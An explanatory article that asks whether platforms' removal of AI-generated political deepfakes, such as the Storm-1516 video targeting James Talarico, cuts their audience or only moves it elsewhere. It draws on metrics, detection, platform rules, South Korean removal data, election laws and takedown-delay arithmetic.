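# Does taking down AI-generated political media reduce its reach or move it elsewhere?

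## What a takedown is meant to do and how its effect is counted

Synthetic political media is video, images or audio, made or altered with AI, that depicts politicians, candidates, voters or election events. Its best-known form is the deepfake, which makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Social media platforms delete some of this material, either on their own initiative or because someone asks or orders them to. Such a deletion is called a takedown, or removal. The aim is usually to keep people from seeing the post, but a takedown may not achieve this, because copies may remain on the same platform, on other platforms, and in news stories about the deletion.

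### The Talarico video

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Texas Senate seat in the 2026 midterm elections, taught English at a San Antonio middle school from 2011 to 2013. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the vote, an X account in the name of one of his former pupils posted a video of a man saying that Talarico had sexually assaulted him at the school. The fact-checking site Lead Stories reached the real former pupil by telephone the next day (*Fact Check*, 2026). He said that he was not the man in the video, that Talarico had never harmed him, and that somebody had probably taken pictures from his Facebook page. An AI-detection tool rated the post's two clips 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. The post was still live when Lead Stories published its article on 21 October.

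Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that researchers at Clemson University and at Graphika and Alethea, two firms that track influence operations, attributed the video to Storm-1516. Storm-1516 is a Russian disinformation operation with reported links to military intelligence. Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, told the Associated Press that part of the reasoning was that the accounts that spread the new material had earlier spread Storm-1516 material (published by MPR News as *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, 2026). This is stronger evidence of who distributed the video than of who made it, and Linvill called the attribution likely, not certain. The Russian embassy did not respond to the Associated Press and has previously denied interfering in US elections.

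By 28 October, when the Associated Press report appeared, X had deleted the first posts and suspended the accounts behind them. Copies were still online on Tuesday 27 October, some with hundreds of shares. The report gives no date for the removal, so the takedown delay (the time between publication and removal) could be anything from one day to about a week. The reported audience in the meantime was large. *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026) cited a *New York Times* figure of close to a million views for the deepfakes as of 22 October. A day later, Meduza cited an NBC News figure of more than 1.3 million views for a single post. The two counts may cover different posts, and the post with 1.3 million views may not be the original.

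Whether the takedown worked depends on what would have happened if X had done nothing. The post had a million views before it was deleted, and copies appeared afterward, which could suggest that the takedown failed. The copies got only hundreds of shares, which could suggest that it succeeded. Neither conclusion is justified without an estimate of how far the post would have spread if it had stayed up.

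A takedown can also help the person a video misrepresents. In the same period, X removed a second video, a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, that used the name and picture of his former intern Haya Akbik. Akbik told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". It matters to someone in her position that a platform stops hosting a false statement in her name, however many people have already seen it. Only the effect on audience can be counted, though, and counting it is difficult.

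### The terms

Reach is the number of different people who see a piece of content, and impressions are the number of times it is seen. A person who plays a clip three times adds one to its reach and three to its impressions. The view count under a post on X is much closer to impressions than to reach, as are nearly all the figures that journalists quote about political fakes, so "a million views" may mean far fewer than a million people.

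Prevalence is the share of all content in circulation, or in people's feeds, that is of a given kind. It depends on what the total includes. A million impressions is a tiny share of everything Americans see on X in a week, but possibly a large share of what they see there about one Senate candidate.

Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren have used such a measure on earlier Storm-1516 stories. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with the two about the study, which covers 11 fabricated stories about the supposed luxuries of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, such as a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery for his wife. Each story introduced a word that practically nobody had used alongside Zelenskyy's name before, so the researchers did not have to collect millions of posts.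 They counted the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy and calculated the share that also contained the story's word, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". That share was close to zero for weeks before each story and averaged about 8% in the week after.

This design is useful because the near-zero weeks represent the world without the story, which gives a built-in comparison. It also counts posts by people who retell the story in their own words, and deleting a video file does not remove those posts. The method partly applies to the Texas case, since the researchers think the same network was responsible. But it needs a word that is new to the conversation, and coverage of Talarico had mentioned teachers and schools long before October. The 8% figure is also an estimate of the stories' effect, so it doesn't measure what removing them would have done.

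Deplatforming means suspending or banning an account, a group or a whole service, rather than deleting one post. X did both in the Talarico case, and the two need to be considered separately because deleting a post affects that post's audience, while suspending an account also affects everything it would have posted next. X uses suspension on a large scale. Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, reported on 16 October that the company had suspended the accounts over alleged links to Iran, China and Russia. The Talarico video went up four days later, which is not surprising if the operators treat their accounts as disposable.

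Displacement means views on copies or on other platforms that would not have happened without the removal. People copy a striking video while the original is still up, and many of those copies would have drawn views anyway. Lead Stories, for example, saved the post to a web archive on 21 October, before X had deleted it. Making that copy was not displacement, though some later visits to it may be, if people go looking for the post after its removal.

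### The arithmetic

Suppose a clip would collect N views if the platform left it alone, and the platform removes it after B views. The removal prevents P = N − B views of the original post. It also causes some number of extra views, E, on copies, on other platforms and in news coverage of the removal. Write D for the ratio E / P, the displaced views divided by the prevented ones. Then:

- Total views with removal = B + E
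- Net reduction = P − E = P × (1 − D)

If a clip is heading for 1,000,000 views and the platform removes it at 400,000, the removal prevents 600,000 views. If displacement then adds 150,000 views elsewhere, D, the ratio of added to prevented views, is 150,000 / 600,000, or 0.25. The clip gets 550,000 views in total, 45% fewer than if it had stayed up. When D is 0, no prevented views are replaced elsewhere. When D is 1, the removal changes only where people watch. When D is above 1, the removal backfires, and the clip gets more views than if the platform had left it up.

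| What happens to a clip heading for 1,000,000 views | Prevented | Displaced | D | Total views | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed at 400,000, modest displacement | 600,000 | 150,000 | 0.25 | 550,000 | −45% |
| Removed at 400,000, heavy displacement | 600,000 | 700,000 | 1.17 | 1,100,000 | +10% |
| Removed at 900,000, modest displacement | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 | 1,050,000 | +5% |

In the last row, displacement is the same 150,000 as in the first, and only the moment of removal has changed. Some kinds of displacement, such as people re-uploading a clip they can no longer find, probably shrink when fewer views remain to be prevented. News coverage may not, because an article about a deleted fake may draw much the same readership whether the deletion prevented 600,000 views or 100,000. So D can change with the timing of a takedown on the same platform and for the same kind of video,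 and a late takedown can have a bad D even if the public reaction is mild.

The percentage also depends on which views are counted. Suppose copies and press coverage would have brought the same clip another 500,000 views with or without a removal. The removal still prevents 450,000 views, but out of 1,500,000 rather than 1,000,000, so the reduction is 30% instead of 45%. The surviving copies of the Talarico video may have been posted because of the removal, or they may have appeared anyway. Upload times would help to separate the two, because the removal cannot have caused copies posted before it.

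Counting people instead of views may give a different result. If 50,000 of the 150,000 displaced views come from people who had already watched the original, those views add nothing to reach. News coverage probably has the opposite effect, because it brings the story to people who would never have seen the post. A removal could therefore reduce impressions a good deal and reach by less.

All of this depends on N, which nobody can observe. The view counter stops when a platform deletes a post, whether the clip would have gained another hundred views or another million. Researchers can estimate N by extending the curve from the hours before the removal, but viral posts tend to slow down, so a straight line drawn from the steep part gives too large an N and makes the takedown look more effective than it was. The other common method is to compare deleted clips with similar clips that stayed up.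 However, platforms are more likely to catch fakes that are spreading fast or that fact-checkers have written about. Those would have had bigger audiences anyway, so the comparison makes removal look less effective than it is. A platform could solve this by choosing at random which rule-breaking fakes to delete, though it is hard to imagine one defending that in the last two weeks of a campaign.

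### Why view counts mislead

Even the public view count on a post before its removal may be wrong. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were inflating the view counts of fake videos on X. According to Meduza's summary of that reporting, a clip could reach as many as 200,000 views within its first hour, after which the count stopped changing, and the posts drew almost no likes or reposts. Real audiences arrive unevenly and trail off, and some viewers like or repost what they watch.

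How fake views change the estimate depends on where they occur. If 200,000 of the 400,000 views that the earlier clip had when the platform removed it were fake, and the rest of the forecast was sound, the clip would have reached 800,000 real views without the takedown. Instead it got 200,000 before the removal and 150,000 through displacement, or 350,000 in all. The true fall is therefore 56%, so the face-value figure of 45% understates the takedown's effect.

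Now suppose the clip is one of those whose view count jumps to 200,000 in the first hour and then stops. Someone who extends the curve from that hour will expect a million views by the fifth. If the platform deletes the clip after the first hour, the forecast implies that the deletion prevented 800,000 views, when P was actually close to zero. Even a handful of news stories about the deletion would then push D above 1, and the takedown would bring the operators attention they could not get from ordinary users.

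The finding concerns a different Russian network, Matryoshka, which had spent weeks posting fake clips of celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. It does not show that anyone inflated the figures for the Talarico video. Real users seem more likely to have spread the surviving copies, some of which have hundreds of shares, although bots can share posts too. Still, the 1.3 million is best read as an upper limit on that post's human audience. Whether likes, replies and reposts grew along with the total is a better check than the total itself.

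### Views, beliefs and votes

Views are an imperfect measure of how many people believe a claim, and a worse measure of how votes change. The formula gives equal weight to a person who watches the clip inside a fact-check and one who sees it in a feed with no warning, though the two probably come away thinking different things about Talarico. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill said that Storm-1516 aims less to make people believe its claims than to change what they talk about, which can influence policymakers who mistake the talk for public opinion. If so, a removal that sets off a week of discussion could serve the operators even if hardly anyone believed the video. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988. His win does not show whether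 the video lost him votes or the takedown helped him, because nobody knows what his margin would have been without the video, or with the original post left up.

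## How fake political media is found, judged and removed

Before a platform can delete a political fake, someone has to notice it and someone has to decide that it breaks a rule. The platform then has to delete it, ideally along with any copies. Some fakes are missed or left up at every stage, and the losses compound. Platforms don't publish the rates for political fakes, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that software, users and outside partners notice 60% of the fakes on a platform, reviewers find that 70% of those break the rules, and the company deletes 90% of the ones its reviewers rule against. Only 38% of the fakes would come down.

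### Detection

Large platforms search for fake political media mostly with automated classifiers, which are models trained on real and synthetic examples to score new files. The tool that rated the Talarico clips is one example. These scores are useful when someone already has a reason to doubt a video, but much less useful for scanning every upload, because very few uploads are deepfakes.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos. Among a million political videos, of which 1,000 are deepfakes, it would flag 950 deepfakes and 9,990 real videos, so fewer than one in eleven flagged videos would be a deepfake. Among 1,000 videos that users have already reported, of which 300 are deepfakes, it would flag 285 deepfakes and 7 real videos. Its flags are more reliable in the second case only because deepfakes make up a larger share of the videos. A platform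 that deleted everything flagged in the first case would mostly delete real footage. To reduce these errors, it can pay people to check the flags, or raise the threshold and miss more deepfakes.

Even a perfect classifier could only detect whether AI made a video, not whether the claim in it is false or whether the person shown consented. Lead Stories settled the Talarico case by telephoning the man supposedly shown in the video. Such checks are slow, and few people are available to do them. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users.

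User reports can miss political fakes because the people who see them first are often followers of the account that posted them, and they have little reason to report them. Opponents have plenty of reason to report posts, even accurate ones.

In some countries an election authority also searches for fakes. South Korea's National Election Commission has had a 440-member team working on false information and defamation since December 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). The team uses Aegis, a detection program from the National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. An official said the commission increasingly depends on Aegis because staff can't tell many of the videos from real footage by eye. The official also said the commission struggles to identify material in closed spaces such as KakaoTalk group chats. A fake that spreads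 mainly by private message may never be found.

Detection can come late even when an image is posted publicly. In May 2026, somebody posted a picture of a man, seen from behind, carrying shopping bags through a market in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket. He looked like Cho Kuk, a candidate in a parliamentary by-election. Users had viewed the image thousands of times before it came out that AI had made it. Cho's campaign denied any involvement. The picture is also hard to judge because it shows no face, contains no words, and doesn't obviously harm or help anybody.

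### What the platforms forbid

The four big platforms mostly label synthetic political media, and they delete it only when it meets some further condition.

| Platform | Usual response to a realistic fake | When it deletes | Politicians' own posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | Label | The post breaks another rule, such as the ban on false information about how to vote | Outside the US, Meta's fact-checkers may not rate what politicians say |
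| YouTube | Label; uploaders must disclose | The manipulation misleads viewers and risks serious harm, or the person imitated wins a privacy complaint | No general exemption, but moderators weigh the public interest |
| TikTok | Label; uploaders must disclose | The post misleads on matters of public importance or breaks local law | Same content rules; politicians and parties may not buy political ads |
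| X | Label, limit or leave up | The post is deceptive and likely to cause widespread confusion or serious harm | A public-interest exception can keep an official's post up |

Meta used to delete some deepfakes simply because they were deepfakes. In February 2024 its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, considered an edited video of President Biden and criticised the policy for covering AI-made speech but not cruder editing that could be just as misleading. Meta then switched to labels, and in July 2024 it stopped deleting videos solely because they were manipulated. An AI-made clip of a candidate confessing to a crime can therefore stay on Facebook with a label if it breaks no other rule.

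TikTok's written rules are stricter. The Korean outlet Digital Today reported from a company briefing in May 2026 that creators must label AI-generated content that looks factual, and that labeled posts must still follow TikTok's guidelines and domestic law. TikTok sometimes adds the label itself when it finds a record of AI generation through C2PA, a technical standard for recording a file's origin.

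When someone complains that a video imitates their face or voice, YouTube is more willing to leave it up if it is parody or satire, or if the person is a public figure. X exempts memes and satire unless they cause significant confusion about whether they are real. These exceptions are hard to apply because satire often depends on context. A clip that is obviously satire on a known comedian's account can deceive people once it is reposted by other accounts.

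Removal also depends on which rule a platform applies. X deleted the first posts of the Talarico video and suspended the accounts behind them, as companies do when they act against a covert network. It might have left the same video up if a real Texan had made it. If X was acting against a network, that would also help explain why copies were still up a week later, since people outside the network may have posted them.

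The rules are hardest to apply to politicians' own posts. In August 2026 Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted on X an AI-made version of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, saying that she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible", which she never said. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that Cooke's lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter at the end of September. He answered with an AI-generated duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt, yelling "cease and desist". The original post seems to fit X's description of deceptive media quite well, but Cooke's recourse was the letter to Van Orden.

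### Campaign advertising that no rule removes

Much of the AI-made political media that Americans saw in 2026 came from campaigns and political groups, which used it openly and mostly legally. The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. It finds these ads through news reports, the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, searches for AI disclaimers and the judgement of its own coders. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published on 4 September, lists at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, with spending of just under $80 million by AdImpact's estimates. In May the group had found 33 ads and about $20 million in spending.

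*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that by mid-October the count had reached 220 ads and more than $137 million across 34 states. The group had identified less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle. Republican advertisers placed 81% of the ads and Democrats 12%. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a total of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter.

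The Wesleyan researchers call their count an underestimate, because AI use is often undetectable and no federal rule requires disclosure. The share of ads with a disclaimer, 27% in October, is probably too high, because disclaimers are one of the things the researchers search for, which makes those ads easier to find.

Nearly half of the 220 showed AI-generated versions of real politicians, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which summarised *New York Times* reporting. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In Oklahoma, a group spent more than $200,000 to air a television ad that showed the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, without any disclosure.

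Other ads are harder to classify. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, made a video in which a synthetic Talarico reads aloud social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier. Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an "AI-generated" label in the lower right-hand corner, in a font that viewers could easily miss. A rule against false claims would probably not cover the ad, because Talarico did write the posts, and the ad might satisfy a rule that only requires a label.

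Platform policies don't cover political ads on television. US law forbids broadcast stations to censor a candidate's own ads, so a station generally has to run a candidate's AI-made ad even if it thinks the ad is deceptive. Stations have more freedom to refuse ads from outside groups.

Even a platform that deleted every fake its rules cover would leave up most of the lawful ads that show synthetic politicians, which limits what takedowns could achieve in an American election. Advertisers were paying tens of millions of dollars to show these ads to voters, while the Storm-1516 video drew perhaps a million views on X.

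### Carrying out the removal

A platform that decides against a post can delete it everywhere, block it in one country, or suspend the account. Platforms usually delete a post everywhere if it breaks their own rules, and block it in one country if it breaks only a local law. A blocked post stays visible abroad, and to anyone in the country who uses a virtual private network to appear to be somewhere else. Few voters may see a fake about a national election this way, though many countries let emigrants vote, and foreign viewers can download the file and send it back.

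Suspension is a much heavier punishment for a real person than for a network of disposable profiles. In each case the platform acts on a post or account it has identified, and if somebody else re-uploads the media, the process starts again unless the platform also searches for copies.

### South Korea's removal programme

South Korea has the largest removal programme for election deepfakes with published figures. Its election law bans people from making, editing or distributing realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before a vote. Outside that period, the material is legal if it is clearly labelled. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March. The maximum penalty for manipulating videos to help or defeat a candidate is five years in prison or a fine of 30 million won (about $21,000), according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment'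 for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*.

In November 2023, a parliamentary committee at first leaned towards allowing AI content with labels, and members discussed how AI could make campaigning cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, who now leads the People Power Party, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and that the potential for abuse was large. The committee moved to a blanket ban, which makes videos much simpler to judge because officials only have to decide whether a video is realistic, AI-made and part of a campaign, not whether it is false or defamatory.

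The ban also catches harmless posts. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why they interfere with posts that fans made out of support.

The commission asked platforms to delete 388 deepfakes during the 2024 general election and 10,510 during the 2025 presidential election. For the 2026 local elections, it had made 8,832 requests by 20 May and 10,319 by 27 May, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The commission made about 210 requests a day that week. At that pace, the total would have reached about 11,800 by polling day a week later, slightly more than in the presidential election.

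The commission's figures count the deepfakes it found and acted on, so a 27-fold rise between 2024 and 2025 doesn't mean there were 27 times as many deepfakes. The tools became cheaper and better in that year, but the commission may also have searched harder, and nobody has an independent estimate of how many deepfakes it missed.

The best available data on how many of the requests worked covers every kind of illegal online election post, not just deepfakes. Jung Heeyong, a People Power Party lawmaker, obtained the commission's data for the national votes of 2022 to 2025. *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*, in Asia Business Daily, reports that the commission detected 251,379 such posts and that 11,105 were still online despite its requests, some after nearly four years. Deepfakes made up only 10,898 of the detected posts, about 4%, while illegal publication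 of opinion polls accounted for 70%.

| Platform | Posts detected | Still online | Reported share left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 79,671 | 8,338 | 9.5% |
| X | 11,615 | 1,374 | 10.3% |
| YouTube | 2,503 | 202 | 7% |

The shares calculated from the counts are 10.5%, 11.8% and 8.1%, slightly different from the reported ones, but the platforms rank in the same order. Together these companies account for 9,914 of the 11,105 surviving posts. At most 1,191 were therefore on Korean news sites and portals such as Naver and Daum, where the commission had detected more than 156,000 posts. So the domestic sites left up less than 1%, compared with roughly a tenth on Meta and X.

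Domestic platforms also deleted posts faster, taking 3.5 days on average, compared with 13.6 days for overseas platforms. The official campaign for a Korean local election lasts about two weeks, so a 13.6-day delay would take up nearly all of it.

These averages are only a rough guide to deepfakes. Many of the domestic cases must have been news articles with unlawful poll results, and an editor in Seoul who gets a letter from the election commission has good reason to fix the page the same week. Someone who posts a deepfake from an anonymous account abroad probably has less reason to comply. The gap between 3.5 and 13.6 days may therefore partly reflect the type of post, not only the nationality of the company. The published averages also don't show how many posts came down within hours and how many took months.

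Prosecutions are rare compared with deletions. By 20 May 2026, the commission had requested 8,832 deletions, while it and other authorities had filed two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings. The first complaint to police under the deepfake provisions concerned Park Seong-jin, a would-be candidate for mayor of a district in Ulsan. He had posted an AI-made news report in which *TIME* magazine chose him as the person to lead the district. He withdrew two weeks after the complaint.

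Police cases did grow. 최 (2026), in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*, reported on 4 December that police had investigated 87 people over deepfakes and similar material in the local elections and referred 26 to prosecutors, up from 26 and 3 in the 2025 presidential election. For most people who post a deepfake in South Korea, though, the likely consequence is that the post is removed.

### Deadlines, liability and the courts

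Korean law relies on removal requests, while Brazil and India put more pressure on platforms. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes from campaigns in 2024, whether they help or harm a candidate. It also made platforms jointly liable, even without a prior court order, if they fail to immediately remove certain kinds of illegal content during the election period. This gives platforms a reason to delete anything doubtful. For the 2026 elections, the court banned new synthetic content depicting candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.

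India's amended IT rules, in force since 20 February 2026, give platforms three hours to act on a removal order from a court or the government, down from 36. The rules apply all year and to unlawful content in general, so they cover election fakes without mentioning them specifically. Three hours is enough time to delete a file but not to dispute its removal. The deadline starts with the order, so it doesn't limit how long a fake stays online before an official notices it.

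The United States has taken the opposite approach, mostly because of its courts. No federal law regulates AI in political ads. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, counts more than 30 states with such laws as of June 2026, and the most common type requires a disclaimer. These laws largely target the people who make and pay for the ads.

A 2024 California law required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes in the months around a vote and gave them 72 hours to act after a report. In August 2025 federal judge John Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. That month he also struck down a companion law against distributing deceptive election media, on First Amendment grounds. One of the plaintiffs, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody campaign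 ad with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. Kohls has also challenged Minnesota's criminal law on election deepfakes, and X sued the state over the same law in April 2025.

The distinction between the two California rulings matters because Congress could amend Section 230 to let states require platforms to remove content, but it can't change the First Amendment by ordinary legislation. A ban on deceptive political speech would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

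A 2019 Texas law makes it a misdemeanour, with up to a year in jail, to make a deepfake video with intent to deceive and have it published within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result, according to the television station KEYT. In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint under the law against the incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign's ads had shown her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's spokesperson called the video "obvious parody", and the campaign took the ads down itself.

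The Talarico abuse video appeared 14 days before the election and looks like a much clearer case under that law. But if the attribution to Storm-1516 is right, its makers are in Russia, and a Texas misdemeanour charge is unlikely to deter them.

### What a proactive removal rate measures

At a briefing before the Korean local elections, TikTok said that, of the content it deleted, it had handled 99% before anyone reported it and had removed 86% of that before anyone viewed it. These figures come from its quarterly transparency report, so they describe its deletions in general, not specifically election deepfakes.

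The 99% is a share of deletions:

- Proactive rate = posts the platform found and deleted itself / all posts it deleted

The proactive rate is the share of deleted posts that a platform found before users reported them, so it leaves out posts that were never deleted. If a platform hosts 1,000 political deepfakes, deletes 99 that it found itself and deletes one more after a complaint, its proactive rate is 99%, even though 900 deepfakes are still online. If users stopped reporting, the rate would rise to 100%, but one more deepfake would stay up. The share of all 1,000 deepfakes that were deleted, 10% in this example, measures how much the platform removes, but calculating it requires an estimate of how many nobody caught.

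The 86% figure has a similar problem. Of the 99 posts that the platform found itself, about 85 had no views when they came down. Deleting those may well have prevented some views, but the figure doesn't show how many, and much of what a filter stops at upload would probably have had few viewers anyway. The other 14 posts had all the views, and one of them might have had a million. Platforms could measure exposure better by sampling views at random and checking how many were of rule-breaking posts. YouTube publishes an estimate of this kind for all its rules combined. A version for political deepfakes would need very large samples, because they make up so little of what people watch.

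### Wrongful removal

Any stage of this process that can miss a fake can also wrongly flag genuine media. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, estimated that one or two in every ten of the company's removals, across all kinds of content, may have been mistakes. The error rate for political deepfakes could be higher because the judgement is more contested, or lower because more people may review each case.

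Satire is especially likely to be removed by mistake, because satirists use the same tools and the same faces as people who mean to deceive. Patrick's "obvious parody" defence shows that a politician can also claim an attack ad is satire. Moderators will leave up some deceptive ads if they accept such claims and remove some real satire if they reject them.

Mistakenly deleting real footage is worse than leaving a fake online. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nate Persily argued that synthetic media duping people is a smaller worry than bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. A platform that deletes a genuine recording after such a denial makes the denial much more convincing. The mistake doesn't show up in a count of prevented and displaced views, because removing a real video of a candidate taking a bribe would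 count as a large net reduction in views, just as if the video were fake.

Courts can correct a mistaken takedown request too late to affect the election. On 13 April 2020, two days before a South Korean general election, the election commission in Daejeon asked the operator of a women's online community to delete three posts for insulting one sex in connection with parties or candidates. The posts were crude, but one mainly attacked the press for singling out two female candidates with criminal records, and another condemned an unknown man who had thrown a stone at a party campaigner. The operator sued. On 11 December 2025, the Supreme Court of Korea held in *정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025) that none of the three posts had broken the election law, and it sent the case back to the lower court.

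None of those posts was a deepfake, and the current 90-day ban leaves officials less to interpret than a rule about insults did. But the timing would be much the same for a video wrongly judged to violate the ban. The request came two days before the vote and the ruling five years and eight months after it.

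## How quickly a takedown must come to reduce views

A post gets most of its views soon after it goes up, so a takedown must come quickly to prevent many of them. Views arrive at very different speeds on different platforms, so takedowns delayed by several days, like those in South Korea, may prevent views on some platforms but not on others.

### How quickly views arrive

The usual measure of how quickly a post gets its views is its half-life, the time it takes to collect half of them. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, measured it on Twitter (now X) soon after the company began publishing view counts. They followed about 5,000 tweets, checking the counts 1,000 times over eleven hours and again after 24 hours. The median tweet had half of its 24-hour views after 79.5 minutes. In a larger sample, views came fastest 72 seconds after posting, on average.

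Most of these tweets had tiny audiences, with a median of seven views after half an hour in the larger sample. The 80-minute figure therefore describes an ordinary tweet and may not apply to a fake that a network of accounts is pushing. The researchers' claim that about 95% of tweets gain no relevant number of views after 24 hours also seems too strong, since by their own count about a third of tweets gained more than 10% more views between the first day and the third.

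Posts on other platforms have longer half-lives than posts on Twitter. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites a compilation by S. M. Graffius that gives half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. These numbers are rough, since the Twitter figure is less than a third of what Pfeffer and colleagues measured, but measurement error can't explain why YouTube's half-life is more than 500 times Twitter's.

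A half-life is also a poor guide to how long the last views take. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020), which uses Facebook data, found that the median time for an item to collect 95% of its views was about three days. If views halved every 105 minutes, an item would reach 95% in under eight hours.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose, as a first approximation, that the rate of new views halves every h hours. If a platform removes a post d hours after publication, then:

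- Share of views prevented = 2^(−d/h)

If a post has a half-life of 6 hours, removing it after 3 hours prevents 71% of its views, after 12 hours 25%, and after 24 hours 6%. The table adds three of the half-lives that Graffius compiled.

| Half-life | Removed after 3 hours | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 minutes (Facebook) | 30% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 6 hours | 71% | 25% | 6% |
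| 20 hours (Instagram) | 90% | 66% | 44% |
| 8.8 days (YouTube) | 99% | 96% | 92% |

Removal after one day prevents very few views in the first row and most of them in the last. YouTube's advantage is smaller in an election, though, because many of the views that a removal prevents would have come after the vote. If somebody uploads a fake to YouTube three days before polling day, it gets only about 21% of its lifetime views by then. Removal after one day prevents 64% of those early views, compared with 92% of lifetime views.

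Platforms don't remove every post after the same delay. Suppose instead that a removal is equally likely at every moment, however long the post has been up, and that the average delay is τ hours. Then the chance that the post is still online after t hours is e^(−t/τ). The rate of new views has meanwhile fallen in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2 / h. Multiplying the two and adding up over time gives the share of views that the post collects, λτ / (1 + λτ), and the rest is what the removals prevent:

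- Share of views prevented = 1 / (1 + λτ)

With a six-hour half-life and delays that vary around a mean of 24 hours, takedowns prevent about 27% of views, compared with 6% when every takedown takes exactly 24 hours. The difference comes from early removals, since about 22% of posts come down within six hours and those account for roughly three-fifths of the prevented views. A platform that deletes a fifth of its fakes quickly and leaves the rest up for days can therefore prevent more views than one that takes a day to remove each.

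An average delay is therefore a poor guide to how many views removal prevents. The South Korean averages were 3.5 days for domestic sites and 13.6 for overseas platforms. Assuming the same six-hour half-life, removal would prevent practically no views on either if every post took exactly the average time. If the times varied in the way just described, removal would prevent about 9% of views on domestic sites and 3% on overseas platforms. The published averages are consistent with either case.

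### What Facebook's removals prevented

Researchers have twice measured how much of a post's audience Facebook cuts off by removing it. They counted engagement (reactions, shares and comments) because CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts, did not show how many people saw a post.

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, used daily records of about two million posts by 2,551 American news publishers and commentators from 14 December 2020 to 15 January 2021. Of these posts, 10,811 disappeared. To estimate how much more engagement each would have received, the researchers took posts from the same page that stayed up and averaged their engagement at each age. They then added up what the average post gained after the age at which the deleted one vanished. They tested the method by simulating the deletion of 10,000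 posts that were still online. Their estimates of total engagement were within 3.2% of the true figure for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones.

During the three quiet weeks before the Capitol riot, the median deleted post lasted 21 hours, and posts on these pages got 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. The removals prevented an estimated 21.2% of the engagement that the deleted posts would otherwise have had. In the days just before and after the riot, removals prevented 25.8%. From 12 January, Facebook also deleted older posts, apparently to apply a new policy. Removals in that period that came more than 30 hours after publication prevented 0.6%.

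In the quiet weeks, only 61 of the 3,843 posts Facebook deleted were viral, but those 61 had collected 44.8% of all engagement on deleted posts. Removing a viral post prevented 7,289 engagements on average, compared with 151 for an ordinary post. Yet viral posts stayed up slightly longer, with a median of 24 hours. A platform with few reviewers would do better to check the fastest-growing posts first.

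In a similar study, *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) measured "prevented dissemination", the share of a post's expected audience that didn't see it because it was removed. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research*, the data cover 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023. The researchers checked English-language pages every six hours and Ukrainian and Russian ones every two. Posts took a median of three hours to get half of their engagement, and removals prevented between 24% and 30% of the predicted total. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked on both studies, said Facebook's feed algorithm is fast and its content moderation is slow.

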